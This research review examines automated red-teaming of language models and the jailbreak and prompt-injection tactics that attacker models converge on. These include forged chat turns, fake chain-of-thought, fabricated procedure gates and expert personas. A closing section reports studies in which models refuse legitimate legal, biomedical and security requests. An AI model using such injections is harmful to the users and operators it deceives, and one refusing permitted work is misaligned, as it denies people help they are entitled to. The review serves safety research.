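PIMiner builds a library of attack strategies from scratch. For each task, one session of Claude Opus 4.7 picks up to three strategies that look suitable. Another session writes an injection, sees how the target agent responds, and revises it, for up to ten tries. After a batch of tasks, a third session sorts the successful injections into strategies and notes where each strategy failed. Wang and colleagues ran this on 20 tasks from each of the benchmarks AgentDojo and IPIArena, against GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

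The library ended up with seven strategies. The largest, with 50 stored examples, is the "fabricated procedure gate", in which the injected text imitates an official process and makes the malicious action look like a required step. The second largest, with 29 examples, is the forged chat turn, which makes text from a tool look like a new message from the user. These two account for about 80% of the examples.

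None of the other five tactics has more than eight. The attacker can imitate a message from somebody the agent already trusts, invent a history in which the user had already approved the action, add a false rule about the format of the answer, place its text in data that the user asked for, or disguise the text as part of a computer program.

Wang and colleagues use these numbers to judge how well each strategy works, but the system also favors strategies that succeeded early. Stored examples partly determine which strategies the attacker sees next, and the attacker also sees summaries of earlier attacks in the same batch. The session that sorts successful attacks is told to create a new strategy only when no existing one describes the attack's mechanism. A strategy with a small early lead could therefore collect most of the later examples.

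The differences between targets have a similar problem, because the system was more likely to try forged chat turns on GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the OpenAI targets. The instructions for the session that picks strategies include the claims that weak models often accept fake markers of who is speaking and that frontier models filter them out. Of the 29 forged turns, 18 worked on GPT-5-nano, while all eight imitations of a trusted person worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

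GPT-Red was trained differently and from a different starting model, but its injections resemble those already described. Wallace and colleagues print eight randomly chosen examples. At least three contain text written to look like the target's own reasoning, a tactic they call a fake chain-of-thought. At least two others present the malicious action as a technical requirement, much like PIMiner's fabricated procedure. Wallace and colleagues report that simple attempts to override the system's instructions appeared early in training, and that fake reasoning appeared only later, as the targets improved.

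Some of their other labels describe attacks that don't mislead the target. In an "edge case" attack, the target's instructions banned special symbols and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic grader would count as a violation. In another example, the attacker asked for such deeply nested data that the target was likely to lose track of the brackets. The first attack exploits an ambiguous rule and the second exploits a limit of the target's abilities, so we learn little about safety training from either.

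### Six groups of tactics

The table shows which groups appear in each of the five lists, counting the printed examples as well as the named tactics. "Partly" marks tactics that could go in a group but fit better in another.

| Group | Li and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Burzyński and colleagues | Clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and role | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | 4 |
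| Legitimate purpose or fiction | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| Continuation and dictated format | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| False premise or false authority | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | 3 |
| Gradual steering over several turns | no | yes | partly | no | no | 1 |
| Disguised wording | no | yes | yes | partly | no | 2 |

False premises are the hardest tactic to separate from the others. An attacker that claims to be a novelist or a student is making a false claim that the target builds on, so a broad definition would cover almost every pretext. The table includes only false statements about the world or about who has authorized something. The clear case in the first column comes from the test on misconceptions, where one prompt described a vampire bite as real and the target explained what would happen next.

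Several injection tactics belong to two groups. A fake chain-of-thought gives the target reasoning to continue, but in the example Wallace and colleagues discuss most fully, the reasoning also cites a policy that doesn't exist. PIMiner's invented history similarly makes the malicious action appear both to continue an earlier exchange and to have the user's approval. Its false formatting rule dictates an answer and backs it with false authority. Its imitation of a trusted person adopts an identity for the authority that comes with it.

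The goal of the attack explains much of the pattern. In the refusal studies, the attacker has to make a harmful request look acceptable, and a role or a purpose can do that. In an injection, the attacker often requests something the agent does every day, such as sending an email, and mainly has to make the instruction appear to come from a legitimate source. This helps explain why false authority dominates the injection lists.

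Many of the gaps in the table come from how the experiments were designed. Only DialTree's list is based on attacks that unfold over a conversation, although GPT-Red also had some training on such attacks. Burzyński and colleagues gave no reward for dictated openings or fiction. A count of one or two therefore doesn't mean that most targets resist the tactic.

### How far to trust the labels

Most of these labels come from researchers who read some of the prompts and described what they saw. Burzyński and colleagues write that the prompts "often" assign an authoritative role, and Guo and colleagues list their ten patterns without saying how many conversations contained each. Guo and colleagues also had three people check a sample of GPT-4o's harm scores, with an agreement of 74.7% on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. That check measures how reliably GPT-4o recognizes a harmful answer,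 but not whether a second reader would have found the same ten patterns.

It is often easier to score whether an attack succeeded than to identify the tactic that worked. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) studies an attacker that has no tools and tries to talk a safety-trained agent into using its tools in a prohibited way. Researchers can check whether the agent made the prohibited tool call, but they would still have to interpret the conversation to decide which tactic persuaded it.

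The number of tactics depends on how finely one divides them. DialTree's list has separate patterns for asking for missing pieces, more specific details and improvements, but one could reasonably call all three gradual steering. Its pattern about inventing private details of real people is tied to a topic, so it's arguably not a tactic. PIMiner's library has ten files, but Wang and colleagues count seven strategies because three of them have a separate version for each benchmark.

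A single prompt can also combine several tactics. Guo and colleagues show a conversation whose first turn has three labels: pretexting, gradual escalation and filter evasion. The one refusal jailbreak that Wallace and colleagues print gives the target a professional role, sets the request in a novel, adds rules that sound protective, and misstates what is being requested. It could go in at least three of the six groups. To find out which parts mattered, a researcher would have to remove them one at a time and see whether the attack still worked.

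Perhaps the most serious problem is that the lists are mostly based on successful attacks. Suppose that 80 of 100 successful prompts use a persona. If 80% of the failed prompts also use one, the persona made no difference on average, and it is common among the successes only because the attacker uses it often. We would need the failed prompts too to know whether a tactic helps.

There is some evidence that PIMiner's strategies also work for other attackers. Wang and colleagues gave the finished library to an older attack method that used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its attacker. With up to ten tries per task, its success rate against GPT-4o-mini, a target PIMiner had not trained on, rose from 14% to 52%. But each entry in the library contains complete successful injections as well as a description of the strategy, so the new attacker may have learned more from the examples than from the descriptions.

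## Whether convergence reflects the target or the attacker

Four of the five lists include a clear example of identity tactics, but this doesn't establish that safety-trained models are especially weak against them. The lists show only what attackers ended up doing, and an attacker can settle on one tactic even when several others would have worked about as well. How often it uses a tactic depends on its training and prior knowledge as well as on the target.

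### How training narrows an attacker

In mode collapse, a trained attacker narrows to one or a few tactics. This is a normal result of maximizing a reward. If one tactic works 60% of the time and another works 50% of the time, the attacker gets less reward on average when it uses the second, so training pushes it to use only the first.

Many training methods counteract this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained attacker's choice of prompts differs from the starting model's. Under this penalty, the best possible attacker writes a prompt *x* with a probability proportional to

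p_start(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*) / β),

where p_start(*x*) is the starting model's probability of writing the prompt and *r*(*x*) is the reward it earns on average. The first factor represents the attacker's habits. The second represents the target's weakness, as scored by the judge.

Suppose the starting model uses tactic A ten times as often as tactic B, and that A succeeds 50% of the time and B 60%. If each success earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the trained attacker still uses A in 79% of the prompts that contain either tactic. If β is 0.02, it uses B in 94% of them. Two researchers who chose these different values of β would report opposite strong preferences, even though the target is the same and only slightly weaker against B.

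Real attackers also learn only from prompts they have written, so a tactic that the starting model almost never uses may never be tried and rewarded.

Burzyński and colleagues varied the KL penalty in a test on a single behavior. Without the penalty, two of three attackers collapsed to near-zero entropy, writing almost the same prompt every time. These two scored about as well as attackers with a moderate penalty, so the reward would not have corrected their loss of variety.

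Padmakumar and colleagues measured variety by how similar in meaning an attacker's successful prompts were to one another. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best of the trained attackers, so reinforcement learning did not add variety by itself. But among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks, so training did not simply trade variety for success.

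The researchers then added a reward for prompts that differed from a reference set written by the untrained model. In one configuration, this made the attacks more varied than the untrained model's and raised the success rate on unfamiliar goals. In another, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. The two configurations differed in the target and in some training settings, and the researchers could not explain the collapse.

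### Fixed and changing targets

An attacker may keep using a wider range of tactics if the target learns to resist the ones that work. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a simple request as an attack, then answers it as the defender, and a classifier scores the result. This method, Self-RedTeam, is mainly meant to make the defender more robust, but the researchers also compared its attacks with those of an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender.

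Late in training, they sampled about 250 attacks from each. GPT-4o assigned every attack its main tactic from a published list of 35.

| Main tactic | Trained alone | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding the request in a detailed context | 86.3% | 27.6% |
| Downplaying the request with more nuanced wording | under 4% | 29.8% |
| Implying the harm without stating it | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| Giving the request a moral justification | under 4% | 10.7% |
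| Pseudonyms or coded language | 3.6% | 6.7% |

The attacker trained alone used the first tactic in 214 of 248 attacks. Liu and colleagues measure the spread as 2 to the power of the entropy, which is the number of equally common tactics that would be just as varied. This number is 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 for self-play.

The first attacker's tactics suggest that the fixed defender may have had a serious gap for requests set in a detailed context. But the counts cover all sampled attacks, successful or not, and don't measure how well other tactics would have worked on that defender. The self-play attacker's variety is also hard to interpret, because that attacker's success rate fell as the defender improved. Some of its tactics may be common because none worked well enough to replace the others.

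The attacker that was trained alone also narrowed its topics. It turned many unrelated requests into requests for disinformation campaigns, and it became much worse at keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Perhaps it had found a topic on which the defender complied easily. If so, the narrowing did reveal something about the target, but a label for the tactic would not show it.

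A changing target was not enough to keep the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning that the model normally writes before each attack, self-play produced less varied attacks than any other method they compared. Self-play also trains the attacker's weights to refuse, which doesn't happen when the attacker is trained alone, so the two attackers in the table differ in more than whether their target changed.

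OpenAI had less success with a single changing target. In preliminary runs for GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues trained one attacker and one defender together, and the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. When they trained only the attacker, it was more likely to collapse and did worse against defenders it had not trained on. The paper gives no figures for either result, and most of GPT-Red's training concerned injection, so it isn't clear why its single-defender runs collapsed when Self-RedTeam's attacker stayed varied.

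OpenAI's solution was to use many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack. No single tactic then works against all of them, so the attacker benefits from finding out what each defender is weak against. GPT-Red can do this during an attack because it has a tool for sending trial versions of the attack to the defender and reading the responses.

In one run, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks found on each one against the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the other defenders, and the researchers conclude that the attacker had tailored them. The attacker's general habits were the same for all nine defenders, so habit alone is a poor explanation for why the attacks differed.

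An attack found on a weak model may fail on a stronger one simply because the stronger one resists more attacks of every kind. To rule this out, we would want to see attacks from each model that work on that model but fail on the other.

### What the attacker knew beforehand

The starting model's habits come from its pretraining and from any examples it imitates before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues varied these examples, comparing the attacker that imitated real WildChat prompts with the one that imitated synthetic UltraChat prompts. The table gives each attacker's success rate on the 50 harmful requests against every target tested, again with the best of 25 prompts.

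| Target | WildChat first | UltraChat first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (training target) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the system message | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the user message | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |

The two attackers look identical when tested only on the small Llama model they trained against. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one succeeded on 13 requests and the other on none, too large a difference to be chance. Their prompts must have differed in some way that affected Claude but not the Llama model. A perfect success rate against one target therefore doesn't show which of its weaknesses the attacker used.

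The comparison can't establish that the human jailbreaks in WildChat explain the better transfer, because the datasets also differed in size and prompt length. UltraChat supplied 1,049,476 training pairs and WildChat only 110,163. Li and colleagues kept WildChat prompts of 128 to 1,024 characters and UltraChat prompts of fewer than 100 tokens, the word pieces that models process. An attacker trained to imitate longer, messier prompts from real people might write attacks that transfer better even if none of those people was attempting a jailbreak. A cleaner test would remove the jailbreaks from WildChat and change nothing else.

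The experiment also doesn't show whether the tactics changed, because the table compares success rates, not the content of the prompts. The UltraChat attacker may have used personas just as often but worded them less convincingly. It was also still subject to human influence, since it started from a Llama model, whose pretraining text would have included online discussions of jailbreaks.

### What transfer adds

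Transfer to another target is useful evidence against explaining convergence by a quirk of the model the attacker trained on. The WildChat attacker, trained on one small open model, succeeded on 98% of requests against Llama-3.3 70B but only 26% against Claude. The Claude result is still more informative, because a different company trained Claude, while Meta trained both the small model and Llama-3.3 70B and probably used similar safety data.

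The failures are harder to interpret because a prompt that failed on Claude may have used a tactic that would have worked with slightly different wording. The attacker had learned to write prompts that raised the small model's probability of agreeing, not Claude's, and the researchers used the same measure to choose the best of 25.

Transfer rates also depend on how generally robust the second target is. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on models it had not trained against, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. Those models may just have been easier to attack, without sharing a particular weakness with the training targets.

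Transfer between models also doesn't show whether an attacker's choice of tactic reflects the target's weaknesses or the attacker's habits. If an attacker always uses personas and its prompts work on five models, we learn that personas work on all five, but not whether a tactic it never tried would have worked better on each.

### A search with no attacker model

RAILS, a random search method from Nurlanov and colleagues, uses no attacker model, so it avoids an attacker model's habits. It adds a short string of random text to a harmful request. At each step, it makes 1,024 variants of the string and keeps the one with the lowest loss. With a single target, it runs for 400 to 600 steps.

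The loss measures how far the target is from giving a fixed opening that agrees to help. For the *k*th token of this opening, the main part of the loss is

100, if the target's own most likely text has already departed from the opening,

−log p_target(*y*ₖ | everything before it), otherwise.

The search therefore has to get the first token right before it gains much from improving the later ones. Because a target can start by agreeing and then refuse, RAILS keeps a record of the strings it has tried. It picks 100 of them, half for their low loss and half from random points in the search, and uses a classifier to check the target's full answers. It then makes its final attempt with the best 20. With 20 tries per request, it succeeded on 90.2% of requests against Llama 2, 92.7% against Llama 3 8B, and all of them against three other small open models.

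Nurlanov and colleagues sort the resulting strings into six strategies: role-play, manipulating instructions, imitating code, technical jargon, unusual formatting, and rare or misspelled language. If random search does rediscover role-play, the target must be part of the reason, because the search does not learn from existing jailbreaks.

But the labels are weak evidence for that conclusion. The strings are close to gibberish, and the printed example of role-play is a fragment that mentions a Swedish chef. Four of the six strategies describe what random strings tend to look like anyway, since a model's vocabulary contains many pieces of code, punctuation and foreign words. The most common labels were formatting and instruction manipulation, not role-play. To show that the search favors any of these strategies, someone would have to label the random starting strings and the unsuccessful ones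 too, without knowing which were which.

The target's answers are better evidence than the strings. In one published case, the string contains scattered words that suggest a dialogue, relationships between characters, and a table. Six of the seven models tested on it answered with invented characters or dialogue, some of them in a table, and the seventh refused. GPT-4 Turbo first objected to the request and then offered a fictional scenario "for educational purposes". So the six models interpreted the fragments as a fictional frame, and the search had found that frame with no examples to copy. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but the answers to all the strings could be checked in the same way.

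The search is also biased by its loss, which rewards a fixed opening in the target's response. Some of the printed strings contain the first word of that opening, so they resemble prompts that dictate how the response should begin. The researchers' choice of loss may explain this resemblance as well as any weakness in the target does.

RAILS can search against several models at once, which helps it find strings that transfer to other models. Strings found on Llama 2 alone worked for 31.7% of requests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 51.2% for strings found on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together. But on GPT-4 Turbo, adding Vicuna and Qwen to Llama 2 lowered the rate from 14.6% to 12.2%, and then replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 raised it to 22.0%. The percentages imply a test set of about 41 requests, so the two changes on GPT-4 Turbo amount to about one and four requests.

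Longer strings worked better on the model used for the search, but shorter ones transferred better to other models. Nurlanov and colleagues suggest that long strings overfit to one model's quirks. If so, an attack's success on its own target may come partly from details unrelated to the tactic we would say it uses.

All these targets date from 2023 and 2024. Developers have changed their safety training a good deal since then, and a string of fragments that worked against Llama 2 may have no effect on a current model that reasons about a request before it answers.

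### How much agreement is worth

Burzyński and colleagues trained several attackers separately, and these often arrived at the same expert and teacher roles. But the attackers shared a base model and a judge, and a small calculation shows how little we can learn about the target from their agreement.

Suppose that a family of base models has a 20% chance of a habit so strong that every attacker trained from it settles on tactic T, whatever the target. Without the habit, an attacker settles on T with a probability of 75% if the target is especially weak against T and 5% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is the probability of what we observe if the target has the weakness, divided by its probability if the target doesn't. For one attacker that settles on T, it is

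(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.80 / 0.24 ≈ 3.3.

For four attackers from the same family that all settle on T, it is

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75⁴) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05⁴) ≈ 0.453 / 0.200 ≈ 2.3.

If the four attackers come from four families with independent habits, we can raise the ratio for a single attacker to the fourth power, which gives 3.33⁴, or about 123. The last column of the table starts from a 20% chance that the target has the weakness.

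| Attackers that all settle on T | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the target is weak against T |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.3 | 45% |
| Four from one family | 2.3 | 36% |
| Four from four families | 123 | 97% |

With these numbers, agreement among four related attackers is slightly weaker evidence than the result from one. If the target's weakness were the only cause, we would expect an occasional exception, so perfect agreement within a family makes a shared habit more likely. With other numbers, the extra attackers would help a little. But as long as the chance of a habit is 20%, attackers from one family can't raise the ratio above 1 / 0.2 = 5, however many there are.

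Real model families fall somewhere between the last two rows. Their pretraining data includes much of the same web text, including many of the same human jailbreaks, so their habits aren't independent. Attackers can also share a reward. Li et al. and Nurlanov et al. both reward a fixed agreeable opening, so if both methods produce dictated openings, the shared reward could explain it even though the searches have almost nothing else in common.

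Attackers from different model families have found some similar strategies. Those based on Llama, Qwen and GPT-5.5 have all produced prompts that give the target a role, but they attacked different targets, and the roles ranged from criminals to professors. This is better evidence that many models are somewhat weak against assigned roles than that any one of them has a specific gap. For prompt injection, Wallace and colleagues report that another group discovered the fake chain-of-thought attack at about the same time as GPT-Red, and that this style of attack works reliably on a wide range of models, which also suggests a general weakness.

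### Planting a known gap

The most direct test would be to give a target model a known gap in its refusals and see whether attackers find it. A researcher could train several copies of one model on the same safety data, but leave out refusals of harmful requests framed as coursework for one copy, as fiction for another, and as questions about the past for a third. Refusal often generalizes, so leaving out these examples might not create a gap, and the researcher may have to add examples of compliance. The researcher would then use a fixed set of test prompts to confirm that each copy is weaker against the intended framing and that the copies are about equally safe elsewhere.

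Next, attackers from several unrelated base models would attack every copy, with several seeds each and a judge that allows all the framings. The researcher would label every prompt, including the failed ones, and compare how often each attacker uses a tactic against the copy with the matching gap and against the other copies. Suppose an attacker uses the coursework framing in 80% of its prompts against the copy with the coursework gap. If it uses that framing in only 10% of its prompts against the other copies, it has found the gap. If it uses it in 75% of them, the tactic is mostly a habit or a response to something all the copies share.

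Some existing experiments partly test whether attackers find a weakness planted in the target. Burzyński and colleagues deliberately weakened their targets before training attackers on them, but they weakened refusals in general, so there was no particular framing to discover. The nine defenders in the GPT-Red experiment had different weaknesses, but Wallace and colleagues had not planted them and so could not check the attacks against a known answer. Yun and colleagues did roughly the reverse, closing gaps in the target as their attacker found them.

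The small models that Chang and colleagues trained would also be convenient targets, because the most effective attack template for each is already known. If attackers adapt their tactics to the target, those tactics should differ between models with different weaknesses.

Attackers may well miss existing gaps. The past-tense gap that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found was large in several models and easy to exploit, yet none of the five lists of attacker tactics includes it. The targets in those studies may not have had the gap, but an attacker that rarely writes questions about the past would probably have missed it anyway. A tactic's absence from a list is therefore poor evidence that the target resists it.

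Varying the size of the planted gap would show how large a weakness has to be before an attacker gives up a tactic it already favors. The formula for the best possible attacker gives a rough prediction. If the starting model uses a tactic a tenth as often as its favorite, that tactic overtakes the favorite only when its success rate is higher by more than β × ln 10. That is 23 percentage points when β is 0.1 and about 5 when β is 0.02.

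## Role-play, personas and professional identities

Identity tactics, the most common group in the attackers' lists, fall into three kinds that probably work for different reasons. A villain persona casts the target as a character without scruples, such as a criminal or an AI with no rules. An expert persona casts it as a professor, a tutor or a senior scientist. A professional pretext presents the person asking as a researcher, an editor or someone else with a legitimate task. Prompts often mix these, because a tutor implies a student and an editor implies a manuscript.

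### Why an identity might weaken refusal

The usual explanation for villain personas draws on *Role-Play with Large Language Models* by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023). A chatbot built on a base model continues a script in which one part is a helpful assistant. Developers define that part with a written preamble and fine-tuning. But the pretraining text contains a huge number of other characters, and everything the user types adds to the description of the part, so a user can steer the model into a different character. Shanahan and colleagues stress that the answers come from a distribution over the characters that fit the conversation so far, never from one fixed character.

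They wrote mainly about base models and did not apply the idea to refusal training, but the extension is simple. For a prompt *x* and possible characters *c*,

P(refusal | *x*) = Σ P(*c* | *x*) × P(refusal | *c*, *x*), summed over *c*.

If refusal training happens almost entirely in the default character, it may raise the second factor for that character and leave it low for the others. Suppose the default assistant refuses a certain request 98% of the time and a villain refuses it 20% of the time. When the assistant has 99% of the weight and the villain has the rest, the model refuses about 97% of the time. A prompt that cuts the assistant's weight to 30% lowers the model's refusal rate to about 43%, even though the assistant would still refuse 98% of the time.

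Telling the target to adopt an expert persona, such as a tutor, is an ordinary instruction and doesn't require a character with bad values. A good tutor gives a full answer, so the instruction competes with the training to refuse. Wei and colleagues classified role-play in general as this kind of conflict.

A professional pretext should work by changing the apparent intent behind the request, which older refusal training relies on heavily. Bayes' rule gives the effect that a stated profession ought to have:

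odds of harm after the claim = odds of harm before × P(claim | harmful asker) / P(claim | honest asker).

Suppose that 5% of the people who send a certain request mean harm, and that 10% of the honest ones mention their profession. If only 5% of the harmful askers claim a profession, the claim lowers the chance that the asker means harm to 2.6%, but if 40% of them do, it raises the chance to 17%. So a target trained on many jailbreaks with false professional claims could reasonably become more suspicious of people who state a profession.

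### Persona modulation and what followed

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) automated the writing of villain personas in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. GPT-4 wrote a question for each of 43 kinds of prohibited content, invented five characters who would gladly answer it, and wrote three prompts to put the target model in each role. The personas raised the share of answers that a classifier judged harmful from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% for Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% for Vicuna-33B, an open model. These rates count all three answers sampled for each prompt, not just the most harmful one. The true rates were probably higher, because the classifier missed about a third of the harmful answers in a hand-labeled sample.

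The near-zero baselines make the effect on refusal look larger than it was. Many of the printed questions are harmless, such as one about the roles of men and women in society, and a model can answer them harmlessly without refusing. For these questions, the persona changed the content of the answer but may not have overcome any refusal. The attack also worked best where the harm lies in a character's opinions. Its average success rate over the three targets was 96% for xenophobia, 83% for disinformation and 81% for sexism.

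Still, the result for Claude 2 contrasts with that of Wei and colleagues, whose role-play attacks all failed on its predecessor, Claude v1.3. The two studies used different requests and standards for success, so their results aren't directly comparable. But the difference is what we would expect if Claude v1.3 had learned to refuse some well-known role-play scripts, and Shah and colleagues had then used characters written for each topic.

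Unlike persona modulation, a later attack greatly reduced explicit refusals without producing many more harmful answers. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model blend and rewrite descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films for 40 generations, keeping those that produced the fewest refusals. They then put the best description in GPT-4o's system prompt and tried each of 520 harmful requests once. Explicit refusals fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, but harmful answers rose only from 3.7% to 4.4%, because GPT-4o mostly deflected instead.

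The search rewarded only the absence of refusals, so a character who changed the subject scored as well as one who helped. Even so, the result counts against the simplest version of the default-character idea, because a new character can remove the usual refusal wording while leaving most of the model's avoidance of harm in place. The persona did strengthen other attacks. When Zhang and colleagues added it to a method that rewrites requests to be more persuasive, harmful answers from GPT-4o rose from 54.6% to 71.2%. It also transferred unevenly between models. A persona evolved on GPT-4o-mini cut explicit refusals from 99.6% to 24.6% on a Qwen model, but only from 99.6% to 87.5% on Llama-3.1 8B.

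Personas can also strengthen refusal. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), casting the target model as a safety monitor raised its refusal rate on a standard set of jailbreaks from 53.2% to 70.9%. A persona can therefore raise or lower refusal, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports supporting evidence from the internals of two model families.

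### From villains to tutors

Burzyński and colleagues used a curriculum in which the target, Gemma, starts with weakened refusals and regains them in stages. For one successful run, they print a prompt from each stage, which gives a rare view of an attacker changing its persona.

| Share of the weakening still in place | How the prompt casts the target |
|---|---|
| 100% | A machine whose safety systems have failed |
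| 80% | An underground technical adviser with no ethical limits |
| 60% | An eminent mentor writing a manual for defensive research |
| 40% | A tutor writing an academic case study |
| 20% | A tutor preparing a graduate assignment |
| 0% | A tutor setting an exam question |

The attacker stops using villain roles early in training. The prompt from the 60% stage comes from step 53, and the one from the last stage from step 309. A modest return of refusals was apparently enough to make the attacker drop the villain, and the role hardly changed as the rest of the refusals came back. All six prompts ask for the same kind of thorough technical answer.

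The run doesn't establish that developers have patched crude personas but not plausible ones, partly because the persona wasn't the only thing that changed. The later prompts also describe the dangerous subject in more neutral terms, which could explain much of their success whichever persona the target is asked to adopt. The attacker might also have moved toward academic language after 300 steps of training against any target. To check, a researcher could train another attacker for just as long against the fully weakened target, and replay the early villain prompts on the unmodified one.

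Transluce trained attackers in 2025 without a curriculum of weakened targets, and they settled on a similar academic setting, scholarly rewriting tasks. These tasks belong with professional pretexts because the asker appears to need help with a text. The curriculum therefore probably doesn't explain the academic setting. The requests may explain it instead. Burzyński and colleagues took theirs from Transluce's study, and nearly all of them ask for technical procedures in chemistry and related fields, which people normally find in textbooks, papers and coursework.

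The topic of the requests may also explain some of the apparent change since 2023. Shah and colleagues mostly wanted offensive opinions and propaganda, which suit a propagandist persona better than a tutor. A propagandist is a poor source of laboratory procedures, so when researchers moved on to technical hazards, the best persona would have changed even if safety training had not.

If villain prompts fail on current models, developers may not have targeted them specifically. A villain prompt makes it explicit that the answer will break rules or hurt people, so it resembles the plainly harmful requests in any set of refusal examples. Ordinary refusal training could teach a model to refuse it without any role-play examples. A tutor's exam question is less like those examples and much more like the harmless requests that the developer wants the model to answer.

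### When honest professionals say who they are

Several experiments from 2026 found that models refused honest users more often when those users stated their profession. This suggests that a professional identity does not simply make the target model more likely to comply.

In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models harmless prompts on sensitive topics, with and without a sentence in which the user claims to be a defense lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court. Both claims made three of the models refuse more often. For Gemma and Apertus, a Swiss model, the increase was larger than with a standard jailbreak prefix that told the model to ignore its restrictions.

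In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a system prompt that described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. They ran 12 harmless protein-design tasks five times each.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,390 requests that students sent to language models while defending live computer systems in a national competition. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. People might mention their authorization mainly when the task sounds dangerous, so the researchers also rewrote the refused requests to remove that mention. The refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%.

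The table gives refusal rates for requests that were legitimate in every case. The French figures are averages over five topics.

| Stated identity and task | Target | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme court counsel, sensitive questions in French | Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 46% |
| | Apertus 8B | 2% | 25% |
| | Gemma 4 E4B | 6% | 13% |
| | Qwen 3 8B | 0% | under 1% |
| Supreme court counsel, real judgments in English | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 69.0% |
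| | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Credentialed researcher, protein design | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% | 61.7% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 100% |
| Authorized defender, computer security | Three 2024 models | 13.7% | 21.8% |

None of these results is conclusive alone. A supreme court's lawyer has little reason to ask many of the general questions in the legal experiment, and the mismatch might look suspicious. That can't explain the large effect on Llama when it was asked to extract information from real judgments, a task that fits the role. But the effect was only 2% to 4% for Apertus in German, so the effect depends on details of each model's training.

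The Claude figures come from only 12 tasks. The confidence intervals for Sonnet, 30% to 54% and 49% to 73%, overlap, although Weidener and colleagues say they do not. Most of the Claude refusals came from a filter in Anthropic's service, so they may be weak evidence of how the model itself learned to refuse. Two other models in the same test, Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro, refused almost nothing with or without the credential.

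The same experiment included an expert persona, which cast the model as a senior biology researcher. With this persona, Sonnet refused 50.0% of the harmless tasks, a rate between those of the other two conditions. However, the prompt also told the model to use judgment about dangerous research, which could have raised refusals on its own.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of authorization with jailbreaks. This would be the second case in the Bayes example, in which attackers make a claim so often that it counts against everyone who makes it. The models in their study date from 2024, but the newer models in the other two experiments behaved similarly. Some effects of identity lack such a sensible explanation. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found 706 prompts that a model completed for users with some stated demographic profiles but not for others,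 although the profile was irrelevant to the task.

Professional identities can help attackers and hurt honest professionals, perhaps partly because of where refusal rates start. Adding an identity can hardly do anything except lower the refusal rate on a request that the target refuses 99% of the time, or raise it on a harmless request that the target almost always answers. An identity that only made the target less consistent would therefore produce both findings.

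The experiments also used a fixed sentence about the user, while a trained attacker tries thousands of prompts and keeps the ones that work. The successful prompts that Burzyński and colleagues describe often assign the role to the target rather than to the person asking. So the evidence that expert personas get harmful requests answered is much better than the evidence that merely claiming a profession does.

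### A gap in the training or a real ambiguity

One view is that a target exposes a shallow gap in its training when it gives a self-described "tutor" something it would have refused to give in answer to a direct request. The published policies of large developers rule out some information, such as serious help with weapons of mass destruction, whatever reason or role the user claims. On this view, a model that refuses the direct request for such information but answers the academic one must have learned to recognize something other than the information it should withhold.

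Research on biology and computer security supports the idea that models often base refusals on the wrong features of a request. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested AI agents on routine research tasks and on tasks with a concealed hazard. The agents refused a significant share of the routine tasks, which the researchers attribute partly to alarming vocabulary, and missed many of the hazards, which could be hidden in something as innocuous as a protein structure file. In the competition data, Campbell and colleagues found that prompts containing words such as "exploit" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for prompts without them. But a classifier that used a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning predicted refusals far better than one that used only the listed words and authorization statements (0.83 versus 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models seem to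 respond to a prompt's general resemblance to harmful requests, and an academic setting could reduce that resemblance without changing the information requested.

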